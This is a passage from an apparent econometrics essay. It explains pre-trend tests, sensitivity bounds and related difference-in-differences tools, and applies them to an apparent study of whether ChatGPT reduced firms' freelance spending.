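Abadie and colleagues show why researchers should usually keep testing for pre-trends. Suppose 50 of 100 studies have a drift, and the test catches half of the drifts and raises no false alarms. Then 75 studies pass, and 25 of them have a drift, so the proportion falls from a half to a third. Screening therefore lowers the average bias as long as the average in those 25 studies is less than 1.5 times the average in all 50 studies with a drift. Screening reduced the average bias in their simulations of divorce rates. It helps least when nearly every study has a drift, because nearly all the studies that pass are then biased too.

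### Showing that the violation is small

The usual test assumes that the gap was stable unless the data show otherwise, so it is easier to pass with noisy data. An equivalence test instead assumes that the violation is large unless the data show that it is smaller than a threshold the researcher has chosen. Alyssa Bilinski and Laura Hatfield proposed such tests for parallel trends in 2018, and Dette and Schumann (2023), in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, developed versions that cover several pre-shock periods together.

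For a single coefficient at the 5% level, the study passes if the absolute value of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below the threshold. Researchers without a natural threshold can report the smallest one at which their study would pass. The table shows this for two invented studies.

| | Small, noisy study | Large, precise study |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-shock coefficient, in points | 0 | 0.3 |
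| Standard error | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Usual test | Passes | Fails |
| Smallest threshold at which it passes an equivalence test | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The noisy study passes the usual pre-trend test, although its data can't rule out a violation of 2 points. The precise study fails the test because of a difference that may be too small to matter.

Dette and Schumann offer tests for several pre-shock periods, based on the largest coefficient, the average coefficient or the root mean square (the square root of the average squared coefficient). Coefficients of +3 and −3 average to zero, so the average is reliable only when all the coefficients have the same sign.

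Dette and Schumann suggest that a smallest passing threshold well below the estimated effect is reassuring. In the payments study, whether it is reassuring depends on the kind of violation. If the coefficient for the fourth quarter of 2021 were 1.7 points with a standard error of 0.6, the smallest passing threshold would be 2.7 points, less than a fifth of the 15-point drop. That would be reassuring if the high quarter was a spike. But the threshold would have to be below 1.7 points to rule out a straight drift as the cause of the entire drop.

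Bilinski and Hatfield's test addresses drift more directly. It compares the estimated effect with and without an allowance for a specific violation, such as a straight-line trend, and checks whether the estimate changes little. In the payments study, though, the allowance for a trend would be very imprecise. If the noise is independent across the four pre-shock quarters, the standard error of the change in the estimate is about six times that of a single quarter's gap. With a quarterly standard error of 0.5 points, even if the gap were perfectly flat before the shock, the test could not rule out that allowing for a trend changes the estimate by up to about 5 points.

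*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent econometric work, calls equivalence tests an improvement over the usual tests because they are sure to have power against large violations, but adds that they do not guarantee a valid confidence interval for the effect. For example, a study can show that the violation before the shock was under 1 point and still report an interval that does not account for a violation of that size.

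### The defence of preliminary tests

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, try to supply that guarantee. They accept the criticisms of the usual tests but worry that researchers will respond by not testing at all. In their view, researchers can learn about later violations from an early one only if it is small, which suggests that the same forces drive both groups. A large violation suggests that the groups were never comparable.

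They turn this into an assumption, which they call conditional extrapolation. If the violations before the shock were below an acceptable level $M$, the violations after it were no more severe. If the early violations were above $M$, nothing limits the later ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate how much the gap changed between each pair of neighbouring pre-shock periods.
2. Combine these changes into one measure of severity, $S$, such as their average absolute size or the largest of them.
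3. Compare $S$ with $M$. If $S$ is larger, stop and report no estimate of the effect.
4. Otherwise, report the estimated effect with a confidence interval that extends $\kappa S$ plus a margin for sampling error on each side.

The multiplier $\kappa$ accounts for small changes that add up over time. If $S$ is the largest change from one period to the next, $\kappa$ is $(T+1)/2$ for the average effect over $T$ post-shock periods.

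This answers Roth's criticism in two ways. The usual test in effect sets $M$ at zero, and because no sample can separate zero from almost zero, chance determines which slightly biased studies pass. With a larger $M$ and a large sample, chance matters little unless the true severity is close to $M$. The wider interval also allows for a violation in the studies that pass, instead of assuming it is zero. In simulations where the early violation was acceptable, the new intervals covered the true effect at the stated rate among studies that passed, while conventional intervals covered it too rarely.

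Mikhaeil and Harshaw acknowledge that the guarantee weakens when the true severity is close to $M$. The assumption is also no easier to verify than parallel trends, since it too concerns what would have happened without the shock. The result can also depend on the researcher's choice of $M$ and of the measure of severity. Mikhaeil and Harshaw compared assault rates in Virginia, which had enacted a law on carrying guns, with those in Maryland. The comparison passed the test when they used the average change from year to year and set $M$ at a fifth of the average outcome. It failed when they used the largest difference from a fixed baseline and set $M$ at half of the average outcome.

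The choice of measure would matter just as much for Stevens. Suppose the gap was 1.7 points too high in the fourth quarter of 2021 and normal in the other pre-shock quarters. If severity means the largest difference from the baseline, the confidence interval for the third quarter of 2025 widens by 1.7 points on each side, and the 15-point drop is still clearly distinguishable from zero. If severity means the largest change from one quarter to the next, it is also 1.7 points, but 13 such changes could add up between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. The interval then widens by 22 points on each side and includes zero. The first measure makes sense if the high quarter was a spike that could recur, and the second if the gap could have started to drift.

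### A placebo test in the third quarter of 2022

Stevens could get further evidence from his coefficient for the third quarter of 2022. He counts it as an effect, but ChatGPT did not exist yet, so any drop by then has another cause. If the coefficient was −3, for instance, only 12 of the 15 points came later.

This is a better placebo test than the two quarters of 2021 because it shows how the gap changed after the baseline. The coefficient would be −1.7 if a straight drift explained the whole drop, and it was −2.5 in the earlier example of regression to the mean. Both lower the coefficient, so they can't cancel each other out. A coefficient close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.6 points or less, would count against both explanations, unless heavy users of freelancers normally spend more in the third quarter.

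If the coefficient for the third quarter of 2022 was clearly negative, comparing it with the third quarter of 2021, which falls in the same season, could help show why. A straight drift would make the gap more than 4 points smaller in 2022 than in 2021. In the regression-to-the-mean example, the gap would be almost 4 points larger in 2022, because that quarter is closer to the one in which Stevens ranked the firms. Drift and regression to the mean could cancel out, so a difference of zero would not rule them out if the gap had already fallen below its baseline.

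He should choose the main test before looking at the results. Including the third quarter of 2022 makes nine tests, one for each of three exposure groups in each of three quarters. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 37%. Testing only the most exposed group in that quarter would keep that chance at 5%.

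## Size: can the pre-period difference explain the whole drop?

Stevens does not dispute the high quarter in late 2021 but replies that the later drop is much larger. That answers the worry only if, without the shock, the gap would have moved about as little in the later period as it had before. The argument from size therefore needs a limit on that later movement, and its strength depends heavily on the form of the limit.

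### A limit on the level

Manski and Pepper (2018) used such a limit in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, which studies US laws on carrying guns using Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. They allowed for the possibility that crime would have moved differently across the states without the law, but only within a bound. According to Rambachan and Roth, they based that bound on the largest differences before the law.

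The same reasoning works for freelance spending. Let $D$ be the furthest that the gap strayed from its baseline before the shock, and suppose that its untreated path never strayed more than $M$ times as far afterwards, so that $|\delta_s| \le M D$. Since each coefficient is the effect plus the untreated movement, the effect must satisfy

$$\beta_s - M D \;\le\; \tau_s \;\le\; \beta_s + M D$$

This interval, the identified range, contains every effect that fits both the coefficients and the limit. It would have the same width even if Stevens knew every coefficient exactly.

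In an invented example, the baseline is the second quarter of 2022. The gap is 3 points above its baseline level in the fourth quarter of 2021, at that level in the other pre-shock quarters, and 15 points below it in every quarter after the shock. With a multiple of 1, the effect lies between −18 and −12 points. With a multiple of 3, it lies between −24 and −6. The range first reaches zero at a multiple of 15/3 = 5, which is the breakdown value. The sort of disturbance that caused the spike could therefore explain the whole drop only if a later one were five times as large.

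That is a demanding thing to believe, and it is presumably what Stevens has in mind.

### A limit on the quarterly change

Rambachan and Roth limit something else. Their relative-magnitudes bound applies to the change in the gap from one period to the next:

$$|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t| \;\le\; \bar M \times \max_{s<0}\,|\delta_{s+1}-\delta_s|$$

Here period 0 is the baseline, and the maximum is the largest change between neighbouring periods up to then. In the illustration this is also 3 points, because the gap rose by 3 going into the fourth quarter of 2021 and fell by 3 coming out of it. At a multiple of 1, the untreated gap can have moved by 3 points one quarter after the baseline, just as before. But it doesn't have to return, and it can move another 3 points in each of the next two quarters.

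The table follows Stevens in treating the third quarter of 2022 as the first one after the shock.

| Quarter | Quarters after baseline | Bias allowed at a multiple of 1, level limited | Breakdown value | Bias allowed at a multiple of 1, change limited | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Q3 2023 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| Q3 2024 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 27 | 0.56 |
| Q3 2025 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 39 | 0.38 |

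By the quarter of the headline estimate, the breakdown value is 15/(3 × 13), or about 0.4. Counting from ChatGPT's actual release date would leave 12 quarters instead of 13 and raise the value to 0.42. The same spike and drop therefore give either a very robust result or a fragile one.

A breakdown value of 0.38 corresponds to an untreated gap that narrows by 1.15 points every quarter for 13 quarters, which is the straight-line drift discussed earlier. Rambachan and Roth's limit permits this drift because a gap that once moved 3 points in a quarter could surely move 1.15 points in another. But the limit restricts only the size of each quarter's change, so we can't use it to judge whether the gap could narrow by that much 13 times in a row.

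The illustration also makes the early quarters look stronger than they should, because it assumes the full drop happened at once, while Stevens reports effects that built up gradually. If the drop had grown by 1.15 points each quarter, limiting the change would give a breakdown value of 0.38 in every quarter. Limiting the level would give 0.38 in the first quarter, rising to 5 in the last.

### Which limit the informal argument uses

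Stevens compares the size of the drop with the size of the early difference. He therefore implicitly limits the level of the gap, but not how fast it could change or for how long.

Limiting the level makes sense when disturbances end by themselves, as when a website project finishes or a seasonal peak passes. Such disturbances can make the gap unusually wide or narrow in 2025, but they do not accumulate over thirteen quarters. The illustration contains some evidence for this view, since the gap returned fully to its earlier level after the spike. Rambachan and Roth's limit does not account for that return because it uses only the size of the largest change, not its direction or what followed it.

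Limiting the change makes sense when each disturbance has a lasting effect on the gap. A firm that replaces a freelancer with an employee doesn't usually switch back the next quarter, and a firm that has moved its bills onto Ramp mostly keeps them there. If different firms do this in different quarters, the movements add up. The early difference is then evidence of how fast the gap moves, but its size in late 2021 is little help in predicting where the gap would be in 2025.

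The size of the drop is strong evidence against a second spike as the explanation, but weak evidence against any cumulative explanation. To justify the limit on the level, Stevens would have to explain what caused the high quarter, and he doesn't.

The height of the early difference also matters. If it is $k$ points and the pattern is otherwise the same, the breakdown value in the final quarter is $15/k$ when the level is limited and $15/(13k)$ when the change is limited. By a standard of 1, the study passes both tests if $k$ is below 1.15 points. If $k$ is between 1.15 and 15 points, it passes only the test that limits the level. Reporting $k$ in Stevens would narrow the disagreement a good deal.

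### Smooth paths

In some studies the worry is a slow process, such as a long-run change in the labour force, and a limit based on one-off shocks fits badly. For these cases Rambachan and Roth offer the smoothness bound, which limits how much the slope of the untreated path may change from one period to the next:

$$|(\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)-(\delta_t-\delta_{t-1})| \;\le\; M$$

Setting $M$ to zero forces the path to be a straight line, and larger values let it bend. $M$ is measured in the units of the outcome, not as a multiple. The documentation for *HonestDiD*, a software package that implements both bounds, applies them to the expansion of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The estimated rise in insurance coverage in the first year survives a relative-magnitudes bound with a multiple of almost 2, and a smoothness bound until $M$ is between 0.02 and 0.03.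 The documentation describes 0.03 as 0.03 percentage points, but the outcome is a share between 0 and 1, so these values are 2 to 3 percentage points. The estimate therefore tolerates a hundred times more bending than that description implies, which shows why it matters to check the units before judging a value of $M$.

The smoothness bound fits the high quarter in the payments study poorly. A path that jumps up by 3 points and back down changes its slope by 6 points at the peak, so no value of $M$ below 6 fits the illustration. Over $h$ quarters, the permitted departure from a straight line grows to $M \times h(h+1)/2$. With $M$ at 6, that is 18 points after two quarters and 546 points after thirteen, which is absurd for the difference between two percentages. A smoothness bound would be useful only if the late 2021 coefficients looked like part of a gentle slope or the spike turned out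 to be noise.

### What else a researcher may know

Rambachan and Roth's method works with any restriction that a researcher can write as a set of linear inequalities. A natural choice is to restrict the direction of the bias. For example, if another policy that raises the outcome takes effect at the same time as the one under study, the bias after the shock should be positive.

In the payments study, the main alternative explanations are regression to the mean, growing firms and bills arriving on Ramp, and each would narrow the gap. If that rules out an upward movement, the effect in the illustration lies between −15 and −12 points, instead of between −18 and −12, at a multiple of 1 with the level limited. ChatGPT could then have caused a drop of at most 15 points. The breakdown value remains 5 because the restriction removes only the paths that would have made the true effect larger.

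Another restriction is that a freelance share can't fall below zero, which excludes the most extreme paths from the identified range. This restriction can't rule out an untreated fall of 15 points unless the gap started below 15 points.

### Sampling error and the French restaurants

The calculations so far treat the coefficients as exact, but both the drop and the pre-period difference are estimates, and multiplying the pre-period difference also multiplies its error. Suppose the standard error is 1 point for the 15-point drop and 0.8 points for both the 3-point spike and the largest quarterly change. If the errors are independent, the breakdown value falls from 5 to about 3.2 when the level is limited, and from 0.38 to about 0.25 in the final quarter when the change is limited.

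Rambachan and Roth's own calculation is more careful. For each candidate value of the effect, they test whether some untreated path within the bound could have produced the estimated coefficients, allowing for sampling error. The robust confidence interval consists of the candidates that pass. Since nobody knows which pre-shock period had the largest true violation, they repeat this for each possibility and combine the intervals. The combined interval covers the true effect at least 95% of the time if the bound holds.

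Their main example is quite similar to the payments study. In July 2009 France cut the value-added tax on sit-down restaurants from 19.6% to 5.5%, and Youssef Benzarti and Dorian Carloni compared restaurants' profits with those of other service firms. The groups had diverged between 2006 and 2007, and a joint test rejects parallel pre-trends at the 1% level. But the changes after the tax cut look larger than any before it.

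With a multiple of 1, the robust interval for 2009 runs from 0.07 to 0.31 in logarithms, or an increase in profits of roughly 7% to 36%. The breakdown value is about 2. How reassuring that is depends on what else happened in 2009. Rambachan and Roth point out that France was in a deep recession, which could easily have affected restaurants differently from other firms. A disturbance twice the size of the worst one in the preceding years is therefore possible.

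The result is weaker over a longer period. At a multiple of 1, the interval for the average effect over all four years after the cut is about twice as wide and includes zero, because the groups have more time to drift apart. Four annual steps were enough to widen the French study's interval this much, and Stevens's headline estimate comes after thirteen quarterly steps.

### Who chooses the multiple

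A sceptic can object that this replaces one untestable assumption with another. Assuming parallel trends means setting the multiple at zero, and setting it at 1 or 2 instead gives a researcher no more data about what would have happened without the shock.

Rambachan and Roth recommend reporting results for a range of multiples along with the breakdown value, so that readers can judge a specific number for themselves. Outside evidence sometimes makes that number easier to interpret. For example, they re-examined a study by Michael Lovenheim and Alexander Willén of how US laws requiring school districts to bargain with teachers' unions affected pupils' employment as adults. The effect for men stops being significant when the slope of the untreated path may change by about 0.01 percentage points between cohorts. That figure is hard to judge by itself, but other research has found that a one-standard-deviation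 improvement in teacher quality raises adult employment by about 0.4 points. The result therefore loses significance if the trend in teacher quality could have shifted by a fortieth of a standard deviation from one cohort to the next, a size that most readers can form an opinion about.

In the same exercise, the original estimate for women was negative and significant, but the pre-shock coefficients were already sloping down. Allowing for a straight-line trend turns the estimate positive. Assuming a nearly straight trend for both sexes therefore implies that the laws lowered employment among men and raised it among women, which needs explaining. If the trend can bend more, a zero effect can't be ruled out for either sex.

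A comparable calibration for the payments study would estimate what share of the most exposed firms would have had to stop using freelancers each quarter, for reasons unrelated to AI, to narrow the gap by 1.15 points. If these firms spent an average of 20% of their budgets on marketplaces, the share would be just under 6% in the first quarter. The rate at which other firms normally stop using freelancers could show whether that is high.

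### A yardstick from four quarters

A more serious weakness here is how little data the limit is based on. Stevens's pre-shock window has four quarters up to the baseline, so three quarterly changes set the limit for the thirteen that follow.

The largest of thirteen draws tends to exceed the largest of three even when nothing about the process has altered. If quarterly changes came from the same normal distribution throughout, the largest of the later ones would on average be about 1.5 times the largest of the earlier ones. Rambachan and Roth call a multiple of 1 a natural benchmark when the periods before and after the shock are similar in number. Stevens has more than four times as many changes after the baseline as before it, so 1 would be a lenient standard for the largest single change. (It is still a harsh one for the total, since it allows every later change to be as bad as the worst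 earlier one.)

Noise can instead make the yardstick too large. Even when the true gap is stable, the largest of several noisy estimates is above zero, so a small study can have a large yardstick merely because it is small. This error makes the conclusion more cautious. The low power of pre-trend tests is not a particular problem here either, because the robust interval allows for violations that a noisy study cannot rule out, rather than assuming they are zero.

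The relative-magnitudes bound assumes that disturbances in the pre-period are representative of those that come later. That is reasonable for seasonal swings and one-off projects, even with a short pre-period, but not for the growth of Ramp's own product. Firms had hardly begun moving their bills onto Ramp in 2021, so the move can have had only a small effect on that year's coefficients, and a multiple of that effect may be far too small to cover what came later.

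### When flat pre-trends give false comfort

If the gap had been perfectly flat before the shock, the yardstick and every multiple of it would be zero, so the breakdown value would be infinite, ignoring sampling error. Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, argues that this can badly overstate how secure a result is.

Difference-in-differences uses the comparison group's change to predict how the exposed group would have changed over the same period without the shock. A researcher could instead use the exposed group's own earlier change. The first prediction can fail because the groups differ, and the second because conditions change over time. If the two predictions agree, the conclusion doesn't depend much on which is right. Leavitt calls the gap between two predictions discordance, and limits the violation of parallel trends to a multiple of the largest discordance between the difference-in-differences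 prediction and any of the alternatives.

Sometimes two groups move together before the shock, and then the comparison group suddenly leaves its old path. The comparison group is still the right guide to how the treated group would have moved without the shock if the cause of the break hit both groups, but not if it hit the comparison group alone, and the data look the same in both cases. A bound based on the pre-shock gap is unaffected by the break because that gap was flat, whereas Leavitt's bound widens.

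His application concerns apartheid South Africa, where the supply of mine workers from Malawi and Mozambique fell sharply after 1974 and the mines hired more Black South Africans instead. He asks whether this moved white voters in mining districts to the far right. Between the 1974 election and the later ones, the right-wing vote share rose by 21.8 points in the 14 districts with gold mines and by 11.3 points in the 139 without, a difference-in-differences of about 11 points. Before 1974, the changes in the two groups between elections had never differed by more than about 3 points. But neither group's share had ever changed by close to 11 points. If the mining districts' own previous change, a fall of 3.5 points, better predicts what would have happened there without the shock, the effect is about 25 points.

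| Breakdown value | Ignoring sampling error | Allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Violation limited by pre-shock differences between groups | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Violation limited by discordance | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The alternative prediction makes the effect larger, so it hardly supports the idea that there was no effect. The breakdown value is low because Leavitt's limit allows equally large errors in either direction. He also warns that a sensitive result isn't necessarily implausible. The Soweto uprising of 1976 probably frightened white voters in every kind of district, which would make the comparison group a good guide.

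Discordance at first seems encouraging for the payments study. The least exposed firms started out spending little on freelancers, so their share probably couldn't have moved far. Suppose it was flat before the shock and then fell by 1 point, while the most exposed firms' share fell by 16. The missing change for the most exposed firms is then predicted to be −1 based on the least exposed firms, and +3, −3 or 0 based on the most exposed firms' own earlier quarters. The largest discordance is 4 points, between −1 and +3. The most exposed firms' share fell 15 points more than the least exposed firms' share, so the breakdown value is 15/4, or 3.75.

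However, this compares a change over thirteen quarters with changes over one. Leavitt notes the mismatch and suggests dividing each change by the number of quarters it covers. The drop is then 1.15 points a quarter, the largest discordance is about 3.1, and the breakdown value is about 0.4. This method, though quite different, also depends on whether movements in the gap accumulate.

### Probabilities instead of a worst case

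Worst-case limits treat every path inside them alike, so thirteen falls in a row count as much as a mixture of rises and falls, although most people would think the mixture far more likely. *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) replaces the limit with a prior, a probability distribution over untreated paths chosen before looking at the results. The method then updates the prior using the pre-shock coefficients and produces a best estimate of the effect and a range, called a credible interval.

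They return to the French restaurants with a prior based on earlier research into how long industry-wide shocks to profits last. In that research, shocks fade, so the prior gives little weight to paths on which restaurants and other firms move steadily apart. Their best estimates are somewhat smaller than the originals, because restaurants were mostly doing relatively well before the tax cut and the prior implies that some of this would have continued. Their intervals exclude zero in three of the four years after the cut.

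If no such research exists, a researcher can estimate the prior from the pre-shock period. One version treats the gap as a random walk, in which each quarter's change is drawn independently and persists. In the running example, the three pre-shock changes are +3, −3 and 0, which average zero and have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Over 13 quarters, such a walk has a standard deviation of about 8.8 points, so the 95% credible interval for the effect runs from about −32 to +2.

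Under another prior, the gap varies independently from quarter to quarter around a fixed level. The four pre-shock quarters average 0.75 points above the baseline, with a standard deviation of 1.3. That puts the effect between about −18 and −13 points.

With a prior, researchers still have to choose between limiting levels and limiting changes, but the choice is less stark. A fall of 15 points has about a 1 in 20 chance under the random walk, but is practically impossible if the gap keeps returning to the same level. Kwon and Roth stress that the prior still matters no matter how precise the coefficients are, because it determines how the observed violations relate to the unobserved ones.

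Estimating the prior also takes many pre-shock periods, and they advise some caution with nine. Stevens has far fewer. Three changes give such an imprecise estimate of the average change that allowing for this uncertainty alone would widen the random-walk interval from 17 points on either side to about 40. For this study, a prior from another source, such as the records of a marketplace that has followed its clients for a decade, would be much more useful than one estimated from 2021.

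### If only part of the drop is false

A breakdown value is for the extreme case of no effect at all, but much less bias is enough to change a conclusion about the effect's size. For example, to claim that ChatGPT caused at least 10 of the 15 points, Stevens could tolerate only 5 points of error. In the illustration, that lowers the breakdown value from 5 to 1.7 when the level is limited, and from 0.38 to 0.13 when the change is limited.

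The rate of substitution divides by the drop, so if a fraction $f$ of the drop is false and the rise in AI spending is entirely real, the true rate is

$$\frac{\text{reported rate}}{1-f}$$

If half of the 15-point drop were due to bias, AI spending per freelance dollar lost would double, from the three cents Stevens reports to six, or from the five cents implied by his headline figures to about 11. The apparent saving would halve. AI would still be much cheaper than the freelancers even with a bias this large, but the "20 to 25x" estimate would no longer hold.

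The range for the drop determines the range for the rate. If the true drop is between 12 and 18 points, the headline rate is between 4.4 and 6.7 cents. If the range for the drop includes zero, the rate has no upper limit. Stevens calculates confidence intervals for his rates from 500 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the firms. These intervals account for sampling noise but not for the bias, because every redraw contains it.

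Bias could also explain part of the tenfold gap between the most exposed firms' rate of 3 cents and the next group's 30 cents. Regression to the mean should be strongest at the top of the ranking, which would inflate the drop there and lower the rate. But if the 30 cents is correct, bias could explain the whole gap only if 90% of the top group's drop were false, leaving a real effect of 1.5 points. The 30 cents is also uncertain because it is based on a drop of only 2 points. If 1 point of that drop were false, the corrected rate would be 60 cents, while the same correction would raise the top group's rate by only about 7%.

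## Persistence: what a lasting drop rules out

Besides the size of the drop, Stevens relies on its persistence. The high quarter came and went, whereas freelance spending at the most exposed firms was still low in 2025. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The difference in late 2021 was temporary.
2. Temporary disturbances have temporary consequences.
3. The drop lasted for years.
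4. So whatever caused the difference in late 2021 did not cause the drop.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it rules out only one alternative explanation. The same test would not rule out a different cause that began later and never went away.

### Whether the gap had returned to normal

To show that the high quarter was temporary, Stevens would need to know the normal level of the gap between the groups. The two quarters after the high one can't establish that level on their own, because they are his baseline and their coefficients average zero whatever the size of the gap. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, warns of a similar problem when the baseline is the average of all pre-shock periods. The pre-shock coefficients then average zero by construction, so readers should compare individual coefficients.

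Better evidence would be a gap in the third quarter of 2021 that matched the gaps in the first two quarters of 2022. The estimates would also have to be precise, because noisy ones can fit a harmful drift just as well as a stable gap. In a hypothetical event study in Sun and Shapiro, tests of these two patterns both give a p-value of 0.7.

The difference doesn't strictly have to be temporary. If the gap was 2 points higher throughout late 2021 and then fell for good in January 2022, the change was complete too early to affect the later coefficients. But a gap that has shifted permanently once could do so again.

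*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) proves that when outcomes depend on their own past values, groups can move exactly in parallel before a shock and still diverge afterwards, even if the shock has no effect. The proof concerns rules that sort units into groups by treating all their pre-shock outcomes alike, such as ranking units by their average. Stevens ranks on a single quarter, but he also requires firms to have bought freelance work in both baseline quarters, and that requirement treats the two quarters alike.

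### How a temporary disturbance can have lasting consequences

The second premise fails if the disturbance raised the baseline or affected which firms ranked as most exposed, because either error can remain in the estimates permanently. It can also fail if a short disturbance leads firms to change how they hire. Suppose a firm hires ten designers through Upwork for a one-quarter rush job in late 2021, hires the best two permanently, and then no longer needs freelancers. Its freelance share stays low for years.

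Habits and contracts can prolong a disturbance too. Botosaru and Liu (2024), in *Time-Varying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Event Studies*, give an example in which 80% of an outcome's level carries over to the next period. A shock adds 1 in the first period, 1.2 in the second and 0.5 in the third. An ordinary event study gives estimated effects of 1, 2.0 and 2.1, so the effect seems to hold steady from the second period to the third even though the shock's new contribution shrinks.

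Botosaru and Liu call the difference a bias because they want to measure each period's new contribution. Someone who wants the total effect up to the third period can use the 2.1, but 1.6 of it carries over from earlier periods. Freelance spending in 2025 could likewise be low mainly because firms got out of the habit of hiring freelancers in 2023.

The same 80% carryover would be a bigger problem if it applied to the high quarter. Suppose something raised the gap by 7 points in the fourth quarter of 2021, and the excess then shrank by a fifth each quarter. The baseline would be about 5 points too high, and an event study would show the following even if AI had no effect.

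| Quarter | Excess in the gap, in points | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | 0 | −5.0 |
| Q4 2021 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| Q1 2022 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
| Q2 2022 | 4.5 | −0.6 |
| Q3 2022 | 3.6 | −1.5 |
| Q3 2023 | 1.5 | −3.6 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.2 | −4.8 |

The false drop is more than twice as large as the early difference, builds up gradually and lasts. For a false drop of this kind to account for all 15 points, the coefficient for the fourth quarter of 2021 would have to be about +6. The problem would then be visible in the third quarter of 2021, because that coefficient would be far below zero.

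### Thirteen quarters with one baseline

Stevens counts thirteen quarters of effects, but each coefficient is a quarter's gap minus the same baseline, so they aren't thirteen separate confirmations of the drop. Roth (2018), in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?*, points out that an error in the reference period therefore enters every coefficient, before and after the shock.

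Suppose the noise in each quarter's gap is independent, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the baseline is the average of $m$ quarters. For any two later quarters $s$ and $t$,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_s) = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right), \qquad \text{Cov}(\hat\beta_s,\hat\beta_t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}, \qquad \text{Corr}(\hat\beta_s,\hat\beta_t) = \frac{1}{m+1}$$

The correlation between any two coefficients is 1/2 with a one-quarter baseline and 1/3 with Stevens's two-quarter baseline. With Stevens's baseline, if there is no effect and one coefficient is significantly negative by chance, any other coefficient has about an 11% chance of being significantly negative too, compared with 2.5% if the coefficients were independent.

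The average of all thirteen coefficients has a variance of $\sigma^2(1/13 + 1/m)$. With a two-quarter baseline, it is only as precise as the average of 2.6 independent coefficients. Following the firms for another decade could not raise this number above 3, because the noise in the baseline would remain. Adding ordinary quarters to the baseline would help more.

Noise that persists from quarter to quarter makes the later coefficients even more alike. In *(Visualizing) Plausible Treatment Effect Paths*, Freyaldenhoven and Hansen (2025) re-examined estimates from a study of a Mexican welfare programme, in which neighbouring coefficients had an average correlation of 0.95. The effect looks definite on the usual chart, because a path of zeros falls outside a confidence band designed to contain the entire true path 95% of the time. Yet a joint test of no effect gives a p-value of 0.33. The reverse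 happens in a simulated example with uncorrelated coefficients, where the path of zeros lies inside the band but the joint test rejects it with a p-value of about 0.0000000015.

A 15-point drop with a standard error of 1 point would be convincing even if it appeared in only one quarter, so the main result doesn't depend on the drop recurring. The claim that the drop was there all along is weaker because it relies on smaller coefficients from earlier quarters.

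*Making Event Study Plots Honest* (Fang and Liebl, 2025) offers a stricter test of that claim. It uses one confidence band for the whole path and replaces the zero line with a reference band that allows for some bias. An effect counts as present throughout a period only if the two bands never overlap during it. If Stevens allowed for 3 points of bias, an early drop of 3.5 points with a margin of error of 1 point would fail this test, even though it is significantly different from zero.

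### Firms that were still spending in 2025

The lasting drop is also measured only among firms that were still spending through Ramp in late 2025. Stevens removes firms that spent less than $2,500 through Ramp in the third quarter of 2025, so a firm that left in 2025 is missing from the estimates for every period, including 2023. The table shows three invented firms that start with the same freelance share.

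| | Freelance and total spending, Q2 2022 | Freelance and total spending, Q3 2025 | Change in freelance share | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $6,000 of $8,000 | $6,000 of $8,000 | 0 points | Yes |
| Firm B | $6,000 of $8,000 | $0 of $2,000 | −75 points | No |
| Firm C | $6,000 of $8,000 | $6,000 of $24,000 | −50 points | Yes |

The two firms in the sample show an average drop of 25 points, although neither cut its freelance spending. The filter excludes Firm B, the only firm that stopped using freelancers. If Firm B replaced them with a free chatbot, the filter has hidden the effect Stevens is looking for, and including the firm would raise the average drop to about 42 points. Excluding it was right if it was going out of business.

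The filter can therefore bias the drop in either direction. Its advantage is that it limits changes in the mix of firms over time. Roth warns that such changes can distort the path when units receive treatment at different dates, and firms leaving the data could also distort it here.

Stevens could check how much the survival filter affects the result by re-estimating the third-quarter 2023 coefficient with every firm that was still active in that quarter. If the drop was 8 points among firms that lasted until 2025 but only 5 points among all firms active in that quarter, the survivors would not be representative of the other firms. He could also report what fraction of each exposure group the filter removes.

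### Explanations that persistence excludes

Despite these problems, a lasting drop rules out several ordinary explanations. One is an accident in a single quarter after the shock, such as a batch of late invoices, which would affect only one or two coefficients.

Seasonality cannot explain the drop either. If heavy users of freelancers always spend less in some quarters, they must spend relatively more in others, so a seasonal pattern can't keep the gap below its baseline all year. It can still distort particular quarters, so the first halves of 2023, 2024 and 2025 are the safest to compare with Stevens's baseline, which covers the same months.

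A brief pause in buying would also have ended by 2025. If firms had frozen their freelance budgets for six months in early 2023 and then resumed, the coefficients would have returned to zero.

Persistence also counts strongly against the explanation that firms bought freelance work early, in late 2021, and so needed less of it later. If they did, and their budgets stayed about the same, the later shortfall should add up to roughly the excess in the high quarter. An excess of 2 points for one quarter would account for a shortfall of 1 point for two quarters. A drop that grew steadily to 15 points over thirteen quarters would add up to about 105 points, more than fifty times that excess.

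A real effect does not have to last. Abadie and colleagues estimate how US divorce rates changed after states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. For about seven years, the reforms raised divorces by around 0.3 per 1,000 people a year. By the ninth year the effect was negative, and it eventually reached about −0.4. One possible reason is that couples who had been waiting to divorce did so after the reforms, leaving fewer unhappy marriages. A single before-and-after estimate, −0.22 with a standard error of 0.16, does not show that the effect changed from positive to negative.

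### The shape of the path

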